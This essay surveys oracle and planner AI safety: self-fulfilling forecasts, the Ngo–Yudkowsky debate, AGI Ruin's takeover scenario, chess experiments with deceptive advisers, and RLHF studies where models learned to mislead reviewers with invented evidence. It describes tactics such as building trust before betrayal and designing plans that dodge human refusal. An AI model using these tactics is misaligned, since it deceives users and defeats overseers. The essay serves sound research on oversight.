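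If forecasts overlap, the message could reach further back in time, because today's oracle may be predicting something that depends on next year's oracle, which may in turn depend on a later one. The hostile AI would need to care about a world it will never see, in which people did read the forecast. It would also have to arise without the forecast's help, so the message could hasten such a takeover but not originally cause it.

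Asking only about the near future makes the scheme much harder to carry out, since the hostile AI would have to take control within days or minutes. People can also break the chain by consulting no oracles after an erasure until the forecast's date has passed, but this may leave them without an oracle for long periods. With one question a day, one erasure in 100 questions and forecasts 30 days ahead, they would go without one nearly a quarter of the time.

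A simpler precaution is to limit the possible answers as well, for instance to whole numbers from 0 to 25. If people vet those few answers, the worst-case bound for a single question holds again, and the erasures still remove the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. However, the oracle can no longer write the long answers that made the design attractive.

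## Systems that write plans for people to carry out

A forecasting system predicts what will happen and leaves people to decide what to do about it, while a planning system recommends what they should do. There are too many possible plans for anyone to vet them all in advance, so the main safeguard is that the system only writes the plan, and people can refuse to carry it out.

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how much safer a very capable system would be if it only wrote plans for people to carry out. Ngo thought this could help a good deal. Yudkowsky thought the danger comes from the search for plans that work, whoever carries them out. That November, Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the disagreement, and Shah's view was closer to Ngo's.

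### Making a plan and acting on it

Ngo imagined a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns steps for reaching the goal. To do this well, it has to predict the consequences of each step and find ways around obstacles. Ngo distinguished this planner from a system that chooses its words for the effects they will have. The planner could describe how to save an imaginary city from a flood without trying to get anybody to build a dam.

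Ngo also gave reasons why training might produce such a planner. Answering questions takes much less long-term memory and sustained motivation than running a company, so training on questions might do little to develop either. In his view, humans seek power mainly because evolution shaped them to do similar things, such as competing to lead a tribe, and an AI with a different history might be clever without being ambitious.

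Yudkowsky asked why having a person carry out an AI's plan would make it safer. Suppose an AI designs a DNA sequence for building microscopic machines. The laboratory makes the same molecules whether the AI sends the sequence directly or a person reads it and retypes it into an email. He suggested imagining a broken time machine that outputs whatever instructions will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind or desires, but following its instructions would still be extremely dangerous.

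He conceded that a planner of the kind Ngo described is possible in principle and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that ordinary training would produce one, because a system that learns to plan for hypothetical situations could also have goals about real ones. With very little extra code, someone could also make the real world the situation it plans for and connect its output to something that acts.

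Ngo then asked whether training could at least get the system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on managing the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a designer of microscopic machines spent 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators, it would succeed. He also doubted that the system would separate the two activities, because in a search for plans, persuading an engineer and choosing a material are both just steps toward the goal.

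Ngo also suggested letting the system output only a short outline. Yudkowsky answered that if a short outline is all people need, they could have written it themselves, and if finding it took superhuman search, the system has already worked through the dangerous details. This reasoning seems incomplete for some questions. A chemist with 1,000 candidate compounds could have written down any of them, but still gains a great deal from learning which one works. Yudkowsky is probably right, however, that the system contributes little when its outline leaves most of the work to people.

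### A cure for cancer

A related argument considers only the plans, not the system that writes them. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to succeed, the argument goes, most plans near the top would involve acquiring a great deal of money, equipment and influence, because these help with almost any difficult project. Most ways of acquiring them would also harm people. A description of everything people care about would be far longer than the instruction "cure cancer", and a plan that satisfies the instruction is unlikely to satisfy the full description by luck. So even an honest oracle, asked for a plan that works, would probably return a harmful one.

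Having people read the plans and reject the bad ones would not work if acceptable plans were very rare. Suppose only one workable plan in 100 million is acceptable and a reviewer needs ten hours to judge each plan. Reading 100 million plans would take a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. If the reviewer also wrongly passes one bad plan in 1,000, about 100,000 bad plans would pass for every good one.

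Developers could guide this search by asking people which of two plans is better and training the system towards the preferred ones, as researchers did to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. This makes the search practical, but it favours plans that look good to the people comparing them, which is how selected errors arise.

The argument is weakened by the fact that nobody has counted what proportion of plans are harmful. That proportion depends on how one counts, and a real search does not pick plans at random. One commenter pointed out that for every plan of the form "build a powerful agent and let it cure cancer", there is a longer plan that spells out what the agent would have done. The claim may therefore hold only for short, simple plans, though those could still be the ones a search finds first.

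### Substituting chess for cancer

Ngo tested the argument by changing the task. He replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", then with writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and, eventually, taking over the galaxy. The same reasoning can be applied to each task. Getting more computers or drugging the opponent would help win a chess game, but chess programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without trying to do either. Ngo granted that the argument probably works for taking over the galaxy, and asked why it should also work for curing cancer.

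The usual answer is that a chess program searches only through legal moves, so it can't find a plan to drug its opponent. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than playing chess, but the problem is similarly isolated from the rest of the world. Curing cancer involves hospitals, money and people, so a search for a cure has to represent them and can find plans that exploit them.

Ngo thought this made sense but still wanted to know why danger begins at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that. He was asking about the first system able to do a given job, which might be far better at science than at gaining power, much as humans are better at building civilizations than at mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that abilities generalize. Any method that learns to drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue ones too, unless somebody takes special care to prevent it.

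The chess example shows that a task's difficulty is not enough to make the search dangerous. It also suggests a precaution, limiting the search to what the task needs. A program that can only propose changes to a protein, one amino acid at a time, cannot propose bribing anybody. Yudkowsky agreed that if designing microscopic machines were the same kind of problem as predicting how proteins fold, people could perhaps do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2, an AI system for protein structures. He didn't expect the two problems to be the same kind.

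### Harmful steps that work

A program can write a harmful plan without being hostile and without any accident. Suppose a hospital wants a plan to reduce its deaths, and a program scores combinations of three measures. Better hygiene would prevent 4% of the deaths, and more nurses would prevent 5%. Sending the frailest patients to another hospital would remove 12% of the deaths from the records, though some of those patients would die on the way. Hygiene and nurses are enough if the managers ask for a 9% reduction, but if they ask for 10%, every combination that reaches the target includes the transfers.

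The program is not scheming, because its only goal is the one the managers gave it. But the transfers are not accidental either. They are a selected error, meaning that the search picked them because they raise the score. They appear every time anyone runs the search, and a better search will find them more reliably. The example also illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that the danger depends on the work people ask for. A slightly more ambitious target turned a harmless plan into a harmful one, but only because the harmless measures ran out at 9%.

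The search might also select for plans that the hospital's board is likely to approve. It would then rank versions that call the transfers "specialist referrals" higher, still without any intent to deceive. Ngo's planner would avoid this second problem if it scored each plan on the assumption that people carry it out. The board's reaction would not affect the score, just as readers' reactions do not affect the reward of a counterfactual oracle. The transfers would remain in the plan, but disguising them would not raise the score.

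### What the people carrying out the plan can add

People who carry out a plan take time, know local conditions and can stop. This helps a lot against accidental errors. If the plan sends 400 patients to a ward with 40 beds, the ward manager will notice, probably before anyone has moved a patient. The hospital can also try the plan in one department for a week. But stopping halfway is also risky. A hospital that closes its old ward on schedule and then abandons the plan before the new ward opens may be worse off than if it had never started.

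The staff may also catch the transfers, because a nurse who knows the patients can see that some won't survive the journey. But the plan may divide the work so that nobody sees all of it. The ambulance dispatcher sees only a new map, and the statistician sees only that deaths are falling. A trial in one department would look like a success because the patients would die elsewhere.

Staff refusal protects less if the program searching for plans takes it into account. A program that predicts how staff will behave gives a low score to any plan they would refuse, so its search moves on to harmful plans they would carry out. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared a good plan to a system that keeps a laser on a distant target. A system that can correct for fog can also correct for people who fill the room with fog to stop it.

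Scoring plans as if everyone will cooperate helps here too, because plans that work around refusals then score no higher for doing so. But such plans may fail when someone is ill or a delivery is late. The hospital could allow for illness and late deliveries but leave deliberate refusal out of the model. That may be hard, because a plan with spare staff for every job can also work when any one person refuses.

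A scheming planner can choose harm that the people involved won't recognize. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then persuades or bribes a person, who doesn't know an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker. The result is a microscopic factory whose products spread around the world and kill everyone at a set time. People carry out the first physical steps, but the delay gives no warning, and nobody refuses because each task looks ordinary.

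Even so, a plan that needs many people has more chances to fail. If 20 people must cooperate, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing the danger and stopping the plan, it succeeds about 12% of the time. A plan that needs only one of them succeeds 90% of the time. A scheming planner would therefore choose plans that need few people, or many people who share a blind spot. The protection also depends on whether people can stop the whole plan or only withdraw and be replaced.

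Having people carry out a system's plan guards only against harm from the plan itself. It offers no protection if the system escapes its confinement to get more computing power while it is still searching for a plan.

### Plans that need adjusting along the way

Research on cancer would involve many experiments whose results nobody can predict, so a complete written plan would have to include instructions for every possible result. Twelve experiments in a row, each with three possible results, could turn out in 531,441 different ways. Similarly, written instructions probably can't enable a beginner to beat a decent chess player, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. One commenter thought that an oracle's best chance would be to teach the beginner some trick openings, which would work only if the opponent fell for one.

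People could instead return to the system after each experiment. Soares argued that a system that revises its plan with people shares the property that worries Yudkowsky with one that revises its plan alone, since both steer events towards a result despite obstacles. But involving people gives them a chance to refuse at every round. The value of that chance depends on the pace of the work. A laboratory that runs one experiment a month can spend a day discussing the next step, but a trading firm that must respond within milliseconds would have to let the system act directly or do without it.

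An oracle whose plans need live adjustment therefore becomes part of an agent only gradually, as the rounds become too frequent for people to judge each one. A plan can also produce an agent in one step if it includes instructions to build a program that will handle whatever comes up. People who followed the plan faithfully would create an agent that acts without them. Some useful answers, such as the structure of a drug, avoid the problem because they don't have to change while someone is carrying them out.

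### Can people check a plan that would change everything?

Yudkowsky's central concern is what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. He uses it to show how powerful the act would have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it.

MIRI argues that people cannot safely get such an act from an AI by checking its plan first. If people already knew how to do it, they wouldn't need the AI, so the plan must rely on something the AI has worked out and people have not. That means they can't trace all of its effects using their own knowledge. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)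 He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

This argument doesn't assume that the AI is hostile, although a hostile AI would make checking harder. Its weak point is the inference that people who can't find a plan can't check one either. Someone who can't guess a safe's combination can easily test a suggested one, but they can't tell from the safe opening whether it also triggered an alarm somewhere else. Similarly, people can often confirm that a plan does what they asked, but confirming that it does nothing else is much harder. Mathematical proofs are the clearest exception, because a program can check them completely. Yudkowsky agreed that a proof that could save the world would be an excellent thing to ask for, but he knew of none.

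Shah had already given perhaps the best reply to this argument in 2021. He argued that a written plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realize where it led. Leaving execution to people therefore raises how intelligent an AI must be to destroy them. Shah thought there was a real chance that this would keep people safe until AI systems were capable enough for a pivotal act.

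Yudkowsky expected the opposite order. His example in the discussion with Shah was a design for microscopic machines, whose megabytes of instructions would eventually put trillions of atoms in place. Such a design is obviously powerful, and no person could check what all the instructions are for. He suspected that optimists avoid this problem by picturing the microscopic machines when asked how powerful the AI is, and the AI giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

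When Yudkowsky pressed Shah for concrete examples, Shah suggested more modest work. An AI might label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, or rewrite the network as a readable computer program. It might also search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, and people could check each input by trying it. Yudkowsky replied that better tools like these would give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but wouldn't show them how to build a system that wasn't. Shah pointed out that developers can use the bad inputs to change a system, by training it on them, as well as to diagnose it.

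Shah's examples show how many small contributions, each of which people can check, could add up to something important. The argument in *AGI Ruin* doesn't rule this out. Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about time. He expects that once one group can build a dangerous AI, others will be able to do so within months or a few years, and that small contributions won't be enough by then. This is a forecast about competition and the pace of research, so it could be wrong even if he is right about the limits of checking.

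His argument also concerns only the most drastic plans, so it gives a hospital little reason to doubt its own ability to check a new staff rota.

### Oracles as a rule for everyone

Even a perfect oracle protects only the people who use it. A company might prefer an agent because it works faster and doesn't need staff to carry out its plans. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in 2016 against "tool AI", Holden Karnofsky's 2012 term for AI that gives advice and leaves the decisions to people. Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, replied that the pressure to use agents makes oracles more useful, because society will have to forbid some kinds of AI anyway and the line between oracles and agents is a convenient one to draw.

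Byrnes proposed a rule that advanced AI systems may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". Outside auditors would have at least some chance of verifying this, whereas under a rule allowing "low impact" agents, people would argue endlessly about how low is low enough. He also expected that a rogue employee would find it more work to turn an oracle into an agent than to remove the restrictions from an existing agent, though he was unsure how much more. If an oracle proved too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one.

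Commenters doubted that the separation between answers and actions would last. One argued that companies and governments have strong incentives to automate decisions, so people might remain formally in charge but have little influence. They would still carry out the plans, but would no longer have time to consider refusing. In a competitive market, people who take time to think about a plan may lose business to those who act immediately.

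Byrnes told one commenter that the essay assumes someone has already built an oracle that is honest and doesn't manipulate people. The essay argues that such a system would be useful, not that leaving execution to people would protect them from a hostile one. He marked the essay as low-confidence from the start, and in 2022 he added a note saying that it has some errors and certainly doesn't reflect his current thinking.

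## Chess players whose advisers may want them to lose

A person who can refuse an AI's plan has to decide when to refuse. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes studying that decision with chess, where programs already play far better than any human. A player faces an opponent of equal strength and receives advice before every move from a much stronger system. A random draw at the start of the game decides whether the advice is meant to make the player win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result.

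The paper proposes this experiment but doesn't report running it. At first the player, the opponent and both kinds of adviser would all be AIs trained by playing many games, as DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero was. Humans could later replace the AI player. The advice might be one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. To test whether the player was using the advice, experimenters could have it choose a move first, then allow it only to keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed.

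Miller and colleagues most wanted to know how low the chance of an adviser being friendly had to be before a trained player would ignore its advice. A threshold of 40% would suggest that people are less able to use an untrusted oracle than a threshold of 20% would.

### Following advice blindly

Suppose first that the player can't judge the advice at all. Let p be the chance that the adviser is friendly. Let a be the amount that following a friendly adviser adds to the player's expected score, and b the amount that following a hostile one takes away, both compared with the player's own choice. Following the advice changes the expected score by

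p·a − (1 − p)·b,

so it is worthwhile only if p·a > (1 − p)·b, which is the same as p > b/(a + b). If good advice helps as much as bad advice hurts, the adviser has to be more likely friendly than hostile. If bad advice costs nine times as much as good advice gains, p has to exceed 90%.

A player with poor prospects has little to lose by listening. In a longer draft that Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) released under the same title, a player may open one of N doors, only one of which hides a prize. Guessing wins with probability 1/N. A friendly adviser raises this to 1, so a = 1 − 1/N, and a hostile adviser lowers it to 0, so b = 1/N. The rule then becomes p > 1/N. With 100 doors, the player should listen even to an adviser that is 98% likely to be hostile.

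Miller and colleagues wanted to keep nearly lost chess positions out of the experiment, since a player desperate enough to follow any advice teaches us little about handling advice with care.

In an even game, the trade is much less favourable. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had a very strong chess program supply a few moves to a weak one playing an equally weak opponent. A win counted 1 and a draw 0.5. Over a million games, one well-timed move raised the weak program's average score from 0.515 to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. One move at a random moment made no real difference (0.512).

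On these figures, a is about 0.19 for a single well-timed move. Keren didn't test sabotage, but suppose one terrible move, such as giving away the queen, would cut the average score to 0.05. Then b is 0.465, and p has to exceed 71% for blind trust to raise the average score. b is larger than a because one bad move can lose the game by itself, while a player who makes one good move still has to win the game.

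### What the player's own judgement adds

Most players can judge advice to some extent. Say the player accepts a friendly adviser's good move with probability g and a hostile adviser's bad move with probability h. The expected change in score is now

p·g·a − (1 − p)·h·b.

Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, a good move gains a = 1, and a bad move loses b = 4. A player who trusts blindly loses 1.5 on average. A player who accepts 80% of the good moves (g) and 10% of the bad ones (h) gains 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. But if the hostile adviser can find bad moves that look just as good as the friendly adviser's, h rises to 80% and the player loses 1.2. Judgement helps only to the extent that h is smaller than g. If they are equal, the condition for listening is the same as for a player with no judgement.

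Miller and colleagues also considered a player who chooses inputs to a mathematical function and receives the output as a payoff. If the player can easily compute the output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little time. If the player can only estimate it, a suggestion that looks good on its merits may be far better or far worse than it seems, depending on who made it. The player therefore has to adjust their estimate for the possibility that someone chose the suggestion to fool them.

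A friendly adviser needs to keep g high, but the strongest move in a position can look bizarre to a human. If the best move would add 0.30 to the player's expected score but the player accepts it only 20% of the time, recommending it adds an average of 0.06. Recommending a plainer move that would add 0.15 and that the player accepts 80% of the time adds an average of 0.12, so an adviser that wants the player to win may do better to recommend the weaker move. Explaining the stronger move may not help much, because a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can.

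### Why a hostile adviser gives mostly good advice

A player would soon stop listening to an adviser that recommended bad moves all game. A hostile adviser therefore has to wait for a position where a bad move looks good and the opponent is likely to punish it. Since a few positions usually decide a game of chess, the adviser can be honest in the others and still make the player lose.

Waiting is also risky for the hostile adviser. Its good advice may leave the player so far ahead that they can win without more help. If the adviser then recommends a bad move that the opponent fails to exploit, the player may notice the danger in time and stop listening.

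Whether a player should trust an adviser who gives good advice depends on what a hostile adviser would lose by giving the same advice. In another of Miller and colleagues' games, the player opens two of many doors, and the adviser suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, worth say 10, and another a small prize worth 1. A friendly adviser names the great prize first. A hostile adviser would never do so, because it would give up 10 to gain trust that it could use only to deny the player 1. A player who finds the great prize can therefore safely follow the second suggestion. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two kinds of adviser behave differently enough for the player to tell them apart.

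Now add a trap behind one door. The player loses 100 if they open that door second, but nothing if they open it at any other time. A hostile adviser will reveal the great prize first so that the player trusts its second suggestion, so the first suggestion no longer shows whether the adviser is friendly. With 1,000 doors, even a player who is 98% sure that the adviser is friendly should ignore the second suggestion. Following it is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 on average, while opening another door at random is worth about −0.1.

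The hospital pharmacist who stops checking after months of excellent advice is in this second game if the harm from one later dose can outweigh the good from all the earlier advice.

### A win with the wrong adviser trusted

In 2023, members of LessWrong tried a version of the experiment with human advisers, after Yudkowsky suggested a similar test. They wanted to know whether people could get useful help with AI alignment from AI systems when some of those systems might be lying. Each player played against a chess program and had three advisers, one honest and two deceptive.

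*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were closer to 1500 or 1600. Zane estimated the program, Komodo 12, at 1200 to 1300. Under the usual formula, Alex, rated about 400 points below Komodo, could expect to score about 9% against it without advice, and an adviser playing in his place could expect about 85%. The four people discussed the moves in a chat channel and used about two and a half of their three hours.

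Zane was the honest adviser, while Adam Yedidia and a forum member called aphyer were deceptive. Both deceptive advisers began by recommending good moves. On move 17, Adam suggested pushing a pawn to d6. Nobody objected much, and the move was Alex's first big mistake. Zane had overlooked the program's best reply.

On move 21, Zane wanted Alex to put his queen on d5. Aphyer privately thought this was the best move, so Aphyer invented a reason against it, warning that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting to help the opponent. Alex moved the queen to d3 instead. The participants later checked the position with a chess engine and found that the queen really could have been trapped on d5. Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a possibly losing mistake and made Alex trust Aphyer more.

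Honest advice looked suspicious too. On move 30, Zane recommended advancing a pawn to f7, a sacrifice that he thought led to a simple win. Everyone distrusted the suggestion, and Alex moved his queen instead. Alex won anyway because the program had already made several blunders. Zane later wondered whether he should have avoided suggesting such suspicious-looking moves, but he thought this was a risky way to help anyone.

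After the game, Alex put 70% on aphyer being the honest adviser. He could still win because he had mostly judged the moves rather than the people. He asked whether each suggestion left him better off than the alternatives, avoided anything that looked risky, and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. He found judging moves much easier than thinking of them, and said the advisers had shown him good moves he wouldn't otherwise have considered.

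Agreement among the three advisers was a good sign because one of them had to be honest, so any move they all supported had the honest adviser's support. A player with only one adviser, whose aims are unknown, has no such check, and this is the situation in Miller and colleagues' proposal. Even with three advisers, the check stops only the sabotage that the honest one can see, and Zane missed the danger on move 17.

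Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex late in the game. The program collapsed before that could happen, a risk that Miller and colleagues had described. Aphyer thought that another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough to sabotage Alex. Alex's win is therefore weak evidence of how he would do against a deceiver with better timing.

### A loss with the liars identified

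The player in the second game, Max, was new to chess. His advisers had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com, and his opponent was Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1400 was probably inflated. The time limit was again three hours.

Max had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers meant. On move 22, a deceptive adviser told him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook at once. The program then took his queen and checkmated him on move 34.

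Afterwards Max was sure that this adviser had been lying. He hadn't realized that there were two liars, but once he knew, he put 90% on the right person as the second. Max lost despite identifying both liars, while Alex won despite trusting one. Losing a queen on somebody's advice makes it easier to tell that they were lying, but by then it is too late to help.

The larger gap in skill seems to have helped the deceivers. Max could follow an argument for only a move or two, so the advisers had to appeal to general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to justify his suggestions.

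Forum members disagreed about whether the confusion and the time pressure had spoiled the test. One argued that people who ask AIs for help with alignment will also be confused and rushed, and that honest advisers should be able to prevent the resulting mistakes. Another replied that a novice who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. If so, we can't tell from the defeat how much harm the deception did.

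### Questioning two advisers about one position

Zane organized only two games. In *AI debate*, Richard Willis (2023) tried a quicker test with single positions, writing the arguments for both an honest and a deceptive adviser.

In one position, the honest adviser recommended moving a pawn to h3, which an engine scored at +2, an advantage of about two pawns. The deceptive adviser recommended h4, which scored −2. A player rated around 1450 on Chess.com questioned both at length and bluffed that he would ignore them and choose his own move. He ended up 75% confident in the deceptive adviser and played h4.

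The two moves he had pretended to consider both scored 0, while good advice would have scored 2 and bad advice −2. Under the rule, he should therefore follow any adviser who is more than 50% likely to be friendly. He applied the rule correctly, but his estimate of p, the probability that the adviser was friendly, was badly wrong.

The deceptive adviser had claimed that Black could not safely capture a certain pawn. The player believed this and never asked the honest adviser about it. Later, he followed an engine's analysis for six moves by each side and still couldn't see why Black was winning. He decided that he had been "way overconfident" and that two more questions to the honest adviser might have exposed the lie.

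In the other position, the same player first leaned towards the honest adviser, then changed his mind because the sequence of moves offered as proof was too long for him to check. Two stronger players also preferred the deceptive adviser's move. But that move was nearly as good as the honest adviser's, and Willis admitted the position was a poor test.

### Honest mistakes and language models

None of these trials had a comparison group with honest but weak advisers. Chris Land, a chess master who volunteered for the games, said that against a reasonably strong opponent almost any human advice looks deceptive, even when nobody intends to deceive. Zane's honest recommendation on move 21 might have lost the game.

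Land also suggested that an adviser could deceive a player by recommending a weak move over even weaker ones and never mentioning the strong one. He argued that players who don't play a strong move have usually overlooked it rather than rejected it. But a weak adviser might make the same recommendation because it had missed the strong move too. An adviser trained only to have its suggestions accepted might also favour moves that look strong over moves that are, which would be a selected error. Controlled studies of reviewers measure that effect far better than these games could.

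An experimenter could isolate the effect of hostility by giving one group of players a saboteur and another an honest adviser whose mistakes, when followed, did as much harm on average. If the players rejected more of the honest adviser's mistakes than the saboteur's, the difference would show how much a saboteur gains by choosing when and how to be wrong. A third group with no adviser would show whether listening to advice helped at all.

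Two games are far too few to reliably detect a fall in the win rate from 70% to 50%. That would take about 90 games in each group. At two and a half hours a game, with a player and three advisers, each group would need about 900 hours of people's time.

A reader of Zane's report suggested giving all five roles to language models with access to chess programs of various strengths. No such tournament seems to have followed, but capable advisers now exist. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own small model, QUEEN, reached 2697, close to a typical grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale, and it explains in ordinary English why its move is better than the alternatives. Other language models judged whether these explanations were coherent, a test that a dishonest explanation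 could also pass.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarizes similar contests between language models, in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games, including the party game Mafia and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. Results varied widely between games. Even when several overseers worked in a chain, they succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 rating points stronger than the first overseer. Those points measured general ability, so they aren't directly comparable to the gap of roughly 700 points between Alex and his advisers.

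Miller and colleagues noted that practice against chess advisers would not prepare people for an oracle that could talk them into acting against their own interests. They also worried that developers who learned to outwit a hostile chess program might conclude they could safely handle a far more capable system.

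## Human reviewers and answers trained to win approval

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's answers. They can't rate all the answers that training requires, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The developers then repeatedly adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

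If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will probably score it highly too, so RLHF can select for those errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by showing reviewers answers from the same model before and after RLHF. They describe their work as the first systematic study of how standard training produces misleading answers, though critics dispute that the training was standard.

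### Reviewers before and after training

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, it chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the puzzle, 34 on average.

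Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, reviewed answers to the passage questions. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide. Ten students with Python experience reviewed the programs, with ten minutes to decide and the option of running each program on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgements, and had already dropped candidates who were careless or simply agreed with the model. The reviewers judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model gave an answer before or after training.

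| Task and training reward | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the reviewers ended up wrong more than half the time.

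The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the reviewers got worse, depending on the task, so a few gullible people weren't responsible for the decline. With only ten people reviewing programs, though, the result for programs was barely statistically significant.

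Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which reviewers noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented statistics, and the reviewer cited them as the reason for agreeing.

The programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on running them. For one puzzle, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its reviewer tried. The program written after training passed 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the reviewer tried.

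### How two simple tests can select errors

The programming task shows most clearly why none of this requires scheming. It had no large collection of human ratings, so Wen and colleagues first watched how their reviewers worked. Because the reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest official tests. This crude reward matched the reviewers' verdicts almost as closely as the reviewers matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

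Suppose a model writes a program that finds the shortest route correctly on maps of up to five towns but fails on larger ones. A reward based on two small maps can't distinguish it from a correct program, and neither can a reviewer who tries two small maps. The model doesn't need to see the reviewers' tests, or even know that reviewers exist, for the program to pass. Training and review both test only small maps, so errors that get past one tend to get past the other.

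In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on an accurate reward, given only for correct answers about the passages and for programs that passed all the tests. Reviewers judged the results on 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. On the passages, reviewers often chose "unsure", because training had done nothing to make the arguments convincing. On the programs, reviewers became more confident, and their confidence was better justified.

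The difference came from what the training rewarded. An accurate reward would be a less reliable remedy for scheming, because a system with a hidden goal could answer correctly when developers could check its answers and give wrong answers only when they couldn't.

A safeguard that works against deliberate sabotage can fail against errors that training favored because they won approval. One group of researchers trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a secret trigger appeared, and built a detector that looked for signs of this in the model's internal activity. The detector scored 99.3% at telling flawed programs from sound ones, where guessing would score 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own models, it did little better than guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that such a failure shows only that the detector doesn't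 carry over from one case to the other. The model might still contain some other trace of which answers are wrong.

That paper is about invented references, which fit the same pattern. People can tell whether an answer is really sourced only by looking up the source, and those who rate answers for training usually skip that time-consuming step. The pharmacists who approved any dose with a guideline attached made the same mistake.

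### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll present the main challenge to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* While trying to extend the experiment, they noticed that their retrained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and that the reward model received no passage at all. They had another AI model, GPT-4o, compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 89% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question.

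The model therefore usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether the answer it gave was right. Training could still reward an argument for sounding convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both programs the full passage, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They attributed the original result entirely to the missing text.

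Their follow-up test doesn't quite support this. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but either the newer model or the new instructions seems to have stopped accuracy from falling.

They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well reviewers would catch the 28% of answers that were still wrong. If reviewers approved 70% of them, as in the original experiment, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and approved. That compares with about 35% in the original experiment and about 24% for a model that is right half the time and whose errors reviewers approve 47% of the time. On these figures, better training would leave people safer overall even if each remaining error were just as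 hard to catch.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on LessWrong. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with little time can't check long articles either. They also argued that cutting long texts is common in training, at least outside the richest companies. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its methods as ordinary practice, not as a deliberately flawed setup.

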